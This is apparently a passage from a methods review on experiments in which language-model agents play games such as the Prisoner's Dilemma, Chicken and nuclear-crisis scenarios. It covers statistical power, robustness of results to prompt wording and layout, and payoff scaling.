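A change in the agents doesn't by itself show that they depend on one another. The more relevant figure is the within-run correlation, ρ, which measures how much more alike agents in the same run are than agents in different runs. It ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 across Zheng and colleagues' main conditions. The design effect, a formula from survey research that *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models, converts this correlation into a loss of information:

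$$D = 1 + \rho(n - 1)$$

Here, n is the number of observations per run. With eight agents and a correlation of 0.13, D is about 1.9, so the eight agents provide as much information as about four independent ones. Adding more agents to a run helps little, because at the same correlation a thousand agents would provide only as much information as about eight independent ones.

The correlation may be much higher between moves in the same game, where agents often copy or punish each other. The 30 Prisoner's Dilemma runs described earlier contain 20 choices each. If the correlation were 0.5, an invented figure, D would be 10.5, and the 600 choices would provide about as much information as 57 independent ones.

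The easiest solution is to summarize each run with one number, such as its cooperation rate, and compare those numbers, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends. Claims about types of model need a larger unit than the run. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that when a study compares several models, the experimental unit is the model. Running one reasoning model 100 times therefore doesn't show how reasoning models in general behave.

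The standard errors for Pechon-Elkins and Chun's corrected bluff rates treat every move as independent. GPT-4o-mini's increase from 0.079 to 0.674 would still be more than three standard errors if the moves within each game were perfectly correlated. Each game had about ten moves in which the player's number was 3 or lower, so perfect correlation would make the standard errors only about 3.2 times as large.

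### How many runs a study needs

With very few runs, no result can be statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues point out that there are only 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three. The lowest possible p-value in a two-sided permutation test, which compares the actual division with all the others, is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per condition, it is 2/70, or about 0.03.

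Being able to detect a realistic difference takes many more. Suppose agents attack in 30% of runs with one prompt, and a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50% with another prompt, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The approximate number of runs per condition is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With $p_1 = 0.3$ and $p_2 = 0.5$, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25)/0.04 = 90.2, so the study needs 91 runs per condition. Detecting an increase to 40% would take about 350 runs per condition. With 30, the researcher could reliably detect only an increase to about 64%. The six trials per condition in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment could detect only very large differences.

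Ratings also require many games. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate that detecting a 50-point rating difference between two models from their win rate alone would take 356 games. They make no claims about which model in a particular pair is better, because each pair played 10 to 18 games of each type.

### What to publish

Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct their paper because they had kept the raw replies. They have published the transcripts and a record of which moves are valid, so others can recalculate the cooperation rates. They plan to release the correction code later.

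The exact version of a model can be impossible to recover later if it isn't recorded. In some of their DeepSeek runs, Zheng and colleagues used one model name for agents that talked and another for agents that didn't, and they did not record the exact versions. The difference between those conditions could therefore come from the conversation or from a change of model.

To let others recompute its scores, a study should publish:

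- the full prompt for every step, including the history that the agent saw
- the exact model version, provider, dates, temperature (the setting for randomness) and token limit
- every raw reply, including empty, cut-off and invalid ones
- the action recorded for each reply, with a mark wherever the software retried, filled in or changed it
- the share of valid replies for each model and condition
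- the code that extracts actions and calculates scores
- the judge's version, instructions and labels, along with the labels from people
- a run number for every move, and the reason for each excluded or replaced run

*Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) shows how to report the last item. Of 135 original trials in one task, 23 produced no usable data. The researchers excluded four more for missing replies and replaced them. They give the exclusion criteria and note that two replacements had a longer time limit.

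## Do results survive a change of wording or persona?

Even if a study records and scores every reply correctly, it may have tested only one description of the game. To check whether the result holds more widely, researchers change the prompt and run the experiment again. If the result differs, its meaning depends on what they changed.

An agent's behavior should not change when the researcher turns its character description from a paragraph into a list, replaces a word in the prompt with a synonym, or reorders the options, because the agent's information and interests stay the same. If its behavior does change, the original result partly reflects how the researcher wrote the prompt.

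Other changes may reasonably affect the result. An agent told that it is playing with a friend, or that defecting means exploiting someone, has information that the payoff table leaves out. People respond to such information too. If the result changes, that helps show where the finding applies.

### One persona in three layouts

Jinyi Ye and three colleagues at the University of Southern California tested different ways of writing the same persona in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, released in May 2026. Two agents built on the same model played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. Every agent had the persona of a strategic player that tries to maximize its long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in its opponent's behavior and stays competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as a prose paragraph,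 a bulleted list or a two-column table.

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the prose. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. In October the researchers published a fuller analysis, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which puts GPT-5.2's cooperation rate at 98.2% with the prose and 23.0% with the list. It also compares the table with the other two layouts. These are the differences in percentage points, where "n.s." means not statistically significant:

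| Model | List minus prose | Table minus prose | Table minus list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 (n.s.) | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 (n.s.) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 (n.s.) |

Prose produced the most cooperation in all four models, but the list and table layouts had no consistent order. GPT-5.2 and Claude agents behaved differently with the list than with the other two layouts, while Gemini agents behaved the same with the list and the table. For DeepSeek, only the table seems to have changed behavior.

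The prose version also differs slightly in wording from the list and the table. It ends with "while staying competitive," which the list turns into a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive." The list and the table contain the same four phrases, though the table adds a label to each. The gap between the list and the table, 74 points for GPT-5.2 and 63 for Claude, is therefore the best evidence that layout matters. Gemini's agents behaved differently only with the prose version, so its gap could come from the wording instead.

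The software recorded a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry, so a layout that caused more unreadable replies would make cooperation look lower. The researchers' logs mark the invalid replies, so others can check for this. Each layout also had only one version. Testing several differently worded lists would show whether GPT-5.2 reacts to lists in general or only to this one.

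### How the opponent changes the effect

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, random moves, always cooperating and always defecting. Against the strategy of always cooperating, GPT-5.2 agents with the table earned 2.00 more points per round than those with the prose and 1.46 more than those with the list.

Defecting against this opponent earns 5 points and cooperating earns 3, so the 2.00-point gap means the table agents must have defected in essentially every round and the prose agents in none. The list agents must have defected in about 27% of rounds. But when two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, the table agents cooperated almost as often as the prose agents, and the list agents mostly defected. So the layout that makes GPT-5.2 least cooperative depends on the opponent.

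*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* summarizes such differences with the interaction effect gap:

$$A = |\Delta_{\text{pair}}| - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{o} |\Delta_o|$$

Here, $\Delta_{\text{pair}}$ is the effect of a new layout on cooperation when two copies of a model play each other, and $\Delta_o$ is its effect against fixed strategy $o$. The gap $A$ is positive when the layout has a larger effect between two copies than it has on average against the fixed strategies. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to the list changed cooperation by 75.2 points between two copies and by an average of 27.1 points against the fixed strategies, so $A$ is 48.1 points. $A$ is also positive for Claude (46.2) and Gemini (28.7). For DeepSeek it is about −9, because the list changed cooperation by only 1.3 points between two copies and by 10.1 against the fixed strategies.

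The researchers conclude that interaction between models can amplify or dampen the effect of a prompt. Amplification is plausible because one defection can provoke another, so a small initial difference can grow. But the prompts also differed between the two settings. Agents in one setting read that the other player was "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing," while agents in the other read that the opponent followed "a fixed external policy." An agent told that its opponent follows a fixed policy has a good reason to try exploiting it, so this difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

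### Moral language, risk and the format of the history

A second test kept the prose persona and changed the description of the game. In the moral version, the agents could "cooperate fairly" or "exploit the other person for personal gain." The May paper calls higher cooperation in this version its most consistent framing result. The October figures are more mixed. Moral framing raised cooperation between two agents by 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.2 for DeepSeek, but the changes for Claude (+0.8) and Gemini (−9.0) were not significant.

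GPT-5.2's 19.3-point increase with moral language also implies a framing effect that the researchers did not set out to test. Cooperation can't exceed 100%, so GPT-5.2 agents cooperated at most 80.7% of the time with the standard description. In the layout experiment, agents with the same prose persona and payoffs cooperated 98.2% of the time. These baselines differ by at least 17 points, nearly as much as the effect of the moral language. This may be because the standard description told agents to maximize their total points over all rounds, while the base prompt printed in the paper asks only for "a reasonable action."

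The third version described cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as "riskier but potentially higher reward." This is misleading, because an agent that cooperates can end up with 0 points while one that defects always gets at least 1. Cooperation was 3.3 percentage points higher for Claude and 6.7 lower for DeepSeek than with the standard description. The other two models showed no significant change.

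The format of the game history made less difference. Agents saw the earlier rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest gap between any two formats was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude and 1.0 for DeepSeek. For Gemini it was 13.8 points, which was not significant because its results varied so much between runs. There is therefore good evidence that the format matters little for the first three models, but the evidence for Gemini is inconclusive.

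### An audit scheme for simulations

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim based on a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it. Their list of possible checks, called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations), separates two kinds of change. Representation-level changes present the same simulation differently, and the list has five types:

- the layout of information
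- the order and placement of instructions
- wording and labels
- the format of the history
- the order in which otherwise identical interactions happen

Design-level changes alter the simulation itself in one of eight areas: the model, the agents' characters and goals, their beliefs and reasoning, their memory, the rules of interaction, outside interventions, the environment, and the size and makeup of the population.

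A companion form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, takes researchers through five steps. They state the claim and what would count as preserving it. They then decide which changes are relevant to the claim, meaning that the change has a real counterpart in the situation under study. Before seeing any results, they fix the alternatives, models, number of runs and acceptable size of change. They report the effects with their uncertainty, and finally they give the claim one of four verdicts:

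| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Robust | The claim holds under every change tested, with enough data to be confident |
| Scope-limited | The claim holds only under some of the relevant conditions |
| Implementation-sensitive | An irrelevant change, such as the layout of the persona, alters the conclusion |
| Inconclusive | The tests were too few or too imprecise |

The researchers applied the card to the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate stably in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and judged it implementation-sensitive because the persona's layout affected the result. They treated moral language as relevant, so its effect means only that the claim should name the framing. For the history format, they said the verdict depends on how large a change a researcher has decided to tolerate. The tolerance has to be set before seeing the results, because a researcher who has already seen a change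 of 6.2 points can choose a tolerance of 7.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* considers three objections, including that every empirical method is sensitive to its settings. Ye and colleagues agree, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this, such as repeating a statistical analysis under many reasonable choices. Language models need their own checks because a prompt can be worded in so many ways and it's hard to predict which wordings matter.

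Another objection is that LLM agents aren't people, so even robust simulations should be used only to suggest hypotheses about society. The researchers reply that others already use simulations to evaluate policies. They think claims that pass an audit deserve more weight than claims that fail, though less than evidence from people. The objection hardly applies to most conflict experiments, which study how AI agents themselves behave.

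The third objection is that these checks take too many resources. Ye and colleagues answer that exploratory studies need fewer checks than causal claims, and that policy advice needs the most. They suggest starting with the choices most likely to affect the claim, trying several alternatives for each, and testing more than one model family before generalizing. Researchers should also say what they left untested.

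In their own experiment, the researchers tested three layouts, three descriptions and four history formats, changing one thing at a time. With four models and 30 runs each, these ten conditions took 1,200 games between pairs of agents. Testing all 36 combinations would have taken 4,320. Without those combinations, the researchers can't tell whether moral language would also help agents that had the list persona, which had much more room to improve.

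Audits also need to be repeated, because their results can change. The two papers also describe a simulated social network in which 100 agents discuss AI regulation. In May, GPT-5.2 agents interacted more with like-minded agents when they saw ten posts instead of five, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In October, the activity change had a significant effect, but showing more posts did not. Stricter statistics explain only part of this reversal, since the estimated effect of showing more posts on the main clustering measure also fell from 0.030 to 0.001.

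### Business partners and friends

Changing the relationship between the players can affect results even more than changing the layout. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a 2024 experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The payoffs were the same in both versions of the prompt, but in one the players were chief executives at a business meeting, and in the other they were friends talking and aiming for a compromise.

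The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and two games with less conflict. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the best reply to cooperation and defecting is the best reply to defection. In the Prisoner's Delight, cooperating is always better, so no dilemma exists. Each cell shows the cooperation rate with the business story, then with the friends story:

| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
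|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 8.7%, 32.3% | 0%, 98.7% | 3.3%, 91.3% |
| Chicken | 13.0%, 34.0% | 0%, 99.0% | 14.0%, 93.0% |
| Stag Hunt | 16.7%, 33.7% | 81.7%, 99.7% | 56.7%, 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19.0%, 43.3% | 100%, 100% | 86.0%, 100% |

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report that the friends story raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 29.7 to 31.6. That interval is much too narrow. The researchers didn't have the original data, so they read the rates off published charts and converted them to counts out of 300. The average increase in the table is 43.8 points, which they multiplied by 0.7 as a deliberately cautious assumption, not as an estimate of the error in reading the charts. The interval covers only random variation in the counts, not the reading error or the choice of 0.7.

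The increases also range from zero to 99 points, which a single average hides. GPT-4 went from never cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma to almost always cooperating, but in the Prisoner's Delight its cooperation rate was already at the maximum.

The researchers also calculate how similarly a model plays with the two stories:

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{JS}}{\log 2}$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 when they are identical and log 2 when they don't overlap at all, so R runs from 0 to 1. Before the cautious adjustment, R in the Prisoner's Dilemma is about 0.94 for GPT-3.5 and 0.05 for GPT-4.

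A model can get a high score and still play badly. GPT-3.5 is the most stable of the three mainly because it rarely cooperates with either story, even in the Prisoner's Delight, where defecting always earns it fewer points. As Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the game completely could get a perfect score.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model is unreliable. Friends usually care about each other's results, so the payoff table may not describe everything they want. The phrase about compromise also comes close to telling the model to cooperate. People also respond to such cues. In a 2004 experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross, participants cooperated at different rates in the same Prisoner's Dilemma depending on whether its name suggested a community or a market.

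Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report little change when they rewrote the prompt for their public goods game as a narrative. Llama-3.3-70B largely kept cooperating, and o1-mini largely kept defecting. However, they tested the narrative on Llama in only one run. Its agents had also contributed almost all their tokens with the original prompt, so a narrative that encouraged cooperation could hardly have raised their contributions. The result makes a collapse like GPT-5.2's less likely for this prompt, but it can't rule out a moderate change.

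### Roles and added sentences in nuclear crises

The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, described earlier, allows a similar comparison for conflict because Jensen and colleagues gave eight models the same crisis scenarios and varied which country was making the decision.

On average, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often for North Korea, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

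The researchers don't call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. It may therefore be reasonable for results to differ by country, and an escalation rate averaged over nine countries depends on which countries are included.

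Adding sentences to the scenario had a smaller effect. Two sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The share didn't change significantly for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one, the share rose significantly only for DeepSeek, by 5.4 points. Because the researchers always added both sentences together, they can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the suggested strike.

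The benchmark can also be used to check whether answer order affects a model's choices, which it shouldn't, because the software shuffled the options for every question. In the escalation scenarios, each of the five positions received between 16.5% and 22.7% of answers, close to the 20% expected if position had no effect. But in the arms control scenarios, which had only two options, Llama 4 Maverick chose the second one 65.3% of the time, as would be expected if position alone decided about 31% of its answers.

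Shuffling the answer options stops a habit of choosing by position from favoring one policy, but it also makes the model look less consistent. Llama gave the same answer in all five runs for only 49% of arms control questions. Since the order changed between runs, some of that disagreement may be a reaction to order rather than randomness. Repeating each question in a fixed order as well would show how much of the disagreement is random.

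Other prompts can reduce escalation. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A change of goal can also reduce escalation, as in the Livermore experiment described earlier, but that is easier to justify as a real difference in the situation. A government that uses a model for advice would not expect the recommendation to depend on the language the model reasons in.

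### Selfish and agreeable characters

Models do respond to the content of a persona. In the GovSim experiments described earlier, groups did worse when one agent had instructions to be selfish or uncooperative.

A persona's content is still a poor guide to how much agents will cooperate. The persona that Ye and colleagues used sounds selfish because it tells agents to look for exploitable patterns, yet pairs of GPT-5.2 agents that received it as prose cooperated in 98.2% of their choices. The persona also mentions long-term payoff, which may have encouraged them to cooperate.

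None of these experiments compares selfish, neutral and agreeable characters in otherwise identical prompts. Such a comparison would also have to vary the layout. If a selfish persona were written as a list and an agreeable one as a paragraph, the layout alone could make GPT-5.2 cooperate 75 points more with the second. Testing three characters in three layouts, with 30 runs of each combination, would take 270 games per model and would show whether the agreeable character cooperates more in every layout.

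### Levels, rankings and directions

Absolute levels, such as how often a model cooperates, are the least reliable kind of result. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% or 23% of the time depending on how its persona was laid out, and GPT-4 cooperated 0% or 99% of the time depending on the story. A statement such as "this model cooperates 80% of the time" therefore needs to be reported with the full prompt.

Rankings of models can also change with the wording. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-3.5 was the most cooperative of the three models and GPT-4 the least when the story was about business, but the order reversed when it was about friends. Rankings changed less when Jensen and colleagues varied only the country. GLM chose nuclear options most often for eight of the nine countries. But the models' order did change with the type of question. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it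 refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. A ranking is more credible when the differences between models are large and the new prompts involve the same kind of decision.

The direction of an effect is the result most likely to survive a change of wording or persona, especially when the change has a clear meaning. The friends story raised cooperation in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and game, and cooperation in the twelfth was already at 100%. The sentences about a threat to survival and a nuclear strike significantly increased nuclear answers in three models and significantly reduced them in none. The effects of changes without a clear meaning, such as the list and the table, are less predictable. Even moral language had no consistent effect across models.

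Most of this evidence, however, shows that a change of wording has the same effect in different models. Researchers usually need to know instead whether a rule or an incentive has the same effect when the wording changes. Lorè and Heydari's data can be used to test this. With both stories, all three models cooperated more in the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is always the better choice for the player, than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the size of the difference depended on the story. For GPT-4, it was 100 percentage points with the business story and 1.3 with the friends story. The smaller difference is four choices out of 300, which could be chance.

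An effect can therefore keep its direction but become too small to matter. Even the direction may not carry over to another model. In the corrected bluffing experiment in the previous section, new prompts transformed GPT-4o-mini's play but left Claude Haiku's unchanged. To test a rule or an incentive properly, researchers can run the experiment with and without it under each of several prompts and report each prompt's effect separately.

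## Do results survive a change in how payoffs are presented?

The comparison of business partners and friends changed only the story, but researchers can also keep the story and change the payoff numbers. In standard game theory, some of these changes leave the game the same, so any change in behavior must come from the presentation. Others produce a different game, even if both versions are called a Prisoner's Dilemma.

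### Which changes leave a game the same

An agent's best choice stays the same if the researcher multiplies all of its payoffs by the same positive number or adds the same number to all of them. If $u$ is the old payoff, the new one is

$$u' = au + b \quad (a > 0)$$

Suppose every payoff $x$ is replaced by $ax + b$, where $a$ is positive. When the agent compares two actions, $b$ cancels out and the gap between them is multiplied by $a$, which doesn't change its sign. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 therefore describe the same game as 50, 30, 10 and 0, or 15, 13, 11 and 10.

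The multiplication has to apply to every payoff, because changing a single number can turn Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the hawk-dove game showed. Adding a constant to every payoff is safe only if agents can't affect the number of rounds. For example, if an attack ends the game, an extra 10 points per round gives agents a new reason not to attack.

The multiplier also has to be positive, because a negative one turns rewards into penalties. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), for example, describes a payoff table as rewards of 10, 6, 2 and 0, and calls Option B cooperation. With those rewards, Option B is the selfish choice. The labels are correct only if the numbers are penalties, which is how a later version of the study describes them. Misreading the sign would turn a cooperation rate of 80% into 20%.

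### Temptations of different strength

The psychologist Anatol Rapoport proposed an index that compares Prisoner's Dilemmas:

$$K = \frac{R - P}{T - S}$$

As before, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation and S the sucker's payoff. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means a stronger case for cooperating.

| T, R, P, S | Index | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Gain from defecting against a defector |
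|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| 50, 30, 10, 0 | 0.40 | 20 | 10 |
| 10, 5, 3, 2 | 0.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 5, 4, 2, 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying the common payoffs by ten leaves the index at 0.4. Another published Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2, has an index of only 0.25, because defecting against a cooperator doubles an agent's payoff. A model that cooperates less in this game than in the common one may simply be responding to a stronger temptation to defect.

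In the game with payoffs of 10, 5, 3 and 2, two agents that take turns exploiting each other average 6 points each per round, while two that always cooperate get 5. A pair with a cooperation rate of 50% can therefore score higher than a pair with a rate of 100%.

The index doesn't capture every difference between games. The first and last games in the table both score 0.4, but greed is the stronger motive to defect in the first and fear is the stronger motive in the last. Papers should therefore print all four payoffs, even if they report the index.

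### Payoffs from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original

*More at Stake* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models play a game the same way when its payoffs are rescaled. In the paper's first version, from January, three models played 1,800 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas in English, French, Arabic, Chinese and Vietnamese. The payoffs were penalties: 2 each if both players cooperated, 6 each if both defected, and, if only one defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. The models often defected more with the smallest penalties, while results at the other two scales were broadly similar.

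These penalties are equivalent to the payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0 in the last game in the table above. The study's game therefore has the same index as the game used in experiments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, but it is a somewhat different dilemma.

A larger version, with data from August and September, has five newer models, ten scales and 10,000 games. These are the cooperation rates at six of the scales, with the range across all ten in percentage points:

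| Model | ×0.01 | ×0.1 | ×1 | ×10 | ×100 | ×1,000 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 40.7% | 40.1% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 54.0% | 57.6% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 65.3% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 69.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 49.4% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.9% | 41.1% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 44.0% | 80.9% | 87.7% | 65.4% | 86.5% | 63.6 |

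Random differences would also produce a positive range, so the researchers shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times. Every model's actual range was larger than almost all the shuffled ones (p ≤ 0.0025). The effect is therefore real for all five models, although it is small for Claude and Qwen.

The models also changed in different directions, so averaging them hides much of the effect. The five-model average has a range of 15.4 points, while the individual models' ranges average 24.9 points.

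Much of the effect appeared in the first round. Grok's first-round cooperation varied by 76 points across the scales. Agents had no history to react to yet, so copying or punishing each other can't explain this difference. First-round ranges are inflated, though, because they are based on fewer choices.

The scale also changed the effect of the persona. Each agent's prompt said either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish." At the original scale and above, Claude and Gemini agents cooperated more when told they were cooperative, as expected. At the two smallest scales, they cooperated more when told they were selfish, by 22 points for Claude and 46 for Gemini. At every scale, Qwen and Grok agents cooperated more when told they were selfish. The researchers suggest that these two models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police, since the game is about two prisoners.

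For four of the five models, cooperation rates varied most across scales in English. Grok's rate in English rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, compared with 39% to 66% in Chinese. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described penalties while telling agents to maximize a reward, so Huynh and colleagues don't attribute differences between languages to language alone. Comparisons between scales within one language are safer because the wording stays the same.

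### Larger benefits from cooperation

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) seems to contradict these results. It gave models a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and told them how similar the other agent's decision-making was to theirs, as a percentage. Without this information, every newer model almost always defected. Six of the nine models switched from full defection at 0% similarity to full cooperation at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected.

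The researchers then changed the payoffs for five of the models. Multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference, but giving each agent extra points whenever the other cooperated lowered the similarity that some models needed to cooperate. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma now cooperated almost fully once similarity reached 10% to 30%, instead of 60% to 80%.

An agent that treats similarity as the chance that the other agent will copy its choice has good reason to respond this way. Suppose the agent expects the other to defect otherwise. With similarity $s$, cooperating earns $sR + (1-s)S$ on average and defecting earns P, so cooperating is better when

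$$s > \frac{P - S}{R - S}$$

The threshold is 1/2 with the original payoffs and stays at 1/2 when they are multiplied by 3 or 10. Adding 3 points for the other agent's cooperation raises R from 2 to 5 and lowers the threshold to 1/5. In the researchers' other test, the threshold is 1/10, which implies an addition of 8 points, although a figure caption lists 7.

With these additions, defecting still earns an agent 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the other agent chooses, so it is still the rational choice under ordinary game theory. But adding 3 points raises Rapoport's index from 0.33 to 0.67, because the pair gains more from mutual cooperation.

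The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Huynh and colleagues found the largest changes when payoffs were smaller than the original ones, which Kundu and colleagues didn't test. At ten times the original payoffs, every model in the Huynh study was within 7 points of its original cooperation rate. Kundu and colleagues took only ten samples per decision, too few to detect a difference of that size. Their payoff tests also left out Grok, the most sensitive model in the Huynh study.

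The studies also differ in how the models answered. Kundu and colleagues had models write out their reasoning, which often included a calculation like the one above. In the scaling study, models used about two output tokens per choice (80,000 tokens for 40,000 choices), so they must have answered almost immediately. Calculating expected payoffs may keep a model's choices from changing when the units change arbitrarily. Testing the same model at the same scales with and without written reasoning would show whether it does.

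### Similarity in Chicken

Kundu and colleagues also tested Chicken. Both agents get 0 if they both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets −1 and the other gets 1. At the mixed equilibrium, agents swerve 90% of the time, and most models swerved about that often when the prompt didn't mention similarity. When the prompt included a similarity score, they usually swerved every time, but Claude swerved only 70% to 90% of the time when similarity was below 80%.

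At 0% similarity, Gemini's swerve rate fell to 70% and Gemma's to 0%. The reasoning was that an agent completely unlike its opponent can go straight without the opponent doing the same. But the opponent receives the same similarity score, and if both reason this way, they crash.

The equilibrium yield rate depends on the stakes here too. If the payoff for a crash were −2 instead of −10, the rate would be 50%, although players would still rank the outcomes in the same order.

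### When a reaction to scale is a flaw

A model may respond to larger numbers as if the stakes were higher. People sometimes do this too, and it can be reasonable, as when someone gambles with 10 cents but not with 10,000 dollars. In game theory, scale doesn't matter when the numbers already express how much an agent values each outcome. Amounts of money, food or prison time don't necessarily do that. If an agent needs seven units of food to survive, multiplying its harvest by ten without changing that requirement creates a different problem.

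In the scaling study's story, the penalties are years in prison. If both prisoners cooperate, each serves about a week at the smallest scale and 2,000 years at the largest. If a model took this literally, it would treat every penalty at the largest scale except 0 as a life sentence, and only a defector can get 0. This would give self-interested prisoners a stronger reason to defect, but Grok agents cooperated 86.5% of the time.

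In all five languages, Grok's cooperation rate fell when penalties rose from 10 to 100 times their original size, then rose again at 1,000 times. This pattern doesn't fit a simple response to higher stakes either, and some of Grok's choices may depend on the particular numbers in the prompt.

Huynh and colleagues suggest several other possible causes, including how models represent numbers below 1 and differences in training. They tested one formatting explanation on Gemini but not on Grok. Writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed Gemini's cooperation by about 1 point, while increasing the penalties tenfold changed it by 9.6 points, so the extra zeros don't explain Gemini's result.

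If the prompt tells an agent to minimize its total penalty and the number of rounds is fixed, the agent has no good reason to respond to the scale of the payoffs. A large effect of scale is then a flaw in the agent's decision-making. It is also a problem for the experiment, because the cooperation rate partly reflects the researcher's choice of units.

### Rankings instead of numbers

Researchers can avoid choosing a payoff scale by telling models only how the outcomes rank. Kundu and colleagues tested this with their Prisoner's Dilemma. The models again cooperated more as similarity rose, but at much lower rates in the range where they were switching from defection to cooperation. The models' reasoning showed that they had filled in numbers themselves, usually 3, 2, 1 and 0 or an equivalent set.

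Payoff numbers contain more information than their ranking. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers every two-player, two-action game with strictly ranked outcomes, points out that using ranks as payoffs assumes equal gaps between outcomes. Payoffs of 11, 10, 9 and 0 have the same order as 3, 2, 1 and 0, but they raise the similarity needed for cooperation from 50% to 90%.

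*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, May 2026) presents the payoffs in a game about war only as a ranking of outcomes. In each period, agents choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. Attacking alone ranks highest, followed by peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin chose a ranking because numbers impose an arbitrary scale and may encourage models to do arithmetic.

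Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions. All games could last up to ten periods, but agents knew this only in the "known end" condition. The rates for each model follow from the published averages and differences:

| Games with an attack | Two agents | Three agents | Known end | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
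| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

The ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, which matters a great deal in this game. Suppose payoffs add up over ten periods, and agents know when the game ends. These two sets of numbers both fit Chupilkin's ranking:

| Attack alone | Peace | Both attack | Attacked while waiting |
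|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

In the last period, attacking is better whatever the other agent does, so both attack. In the period before, an agent that expects the other to wait can earn 10 points by attacking alone. If it waits instead, it gets one more period of peace and then the final mutual attack, which together earn 9 + 5 = 14 points with the first set of payoffs but only 2 + 1 = 3 with the second. The first set therefore allows peace until the last period, while the second gives agents a reason to attack from the start.

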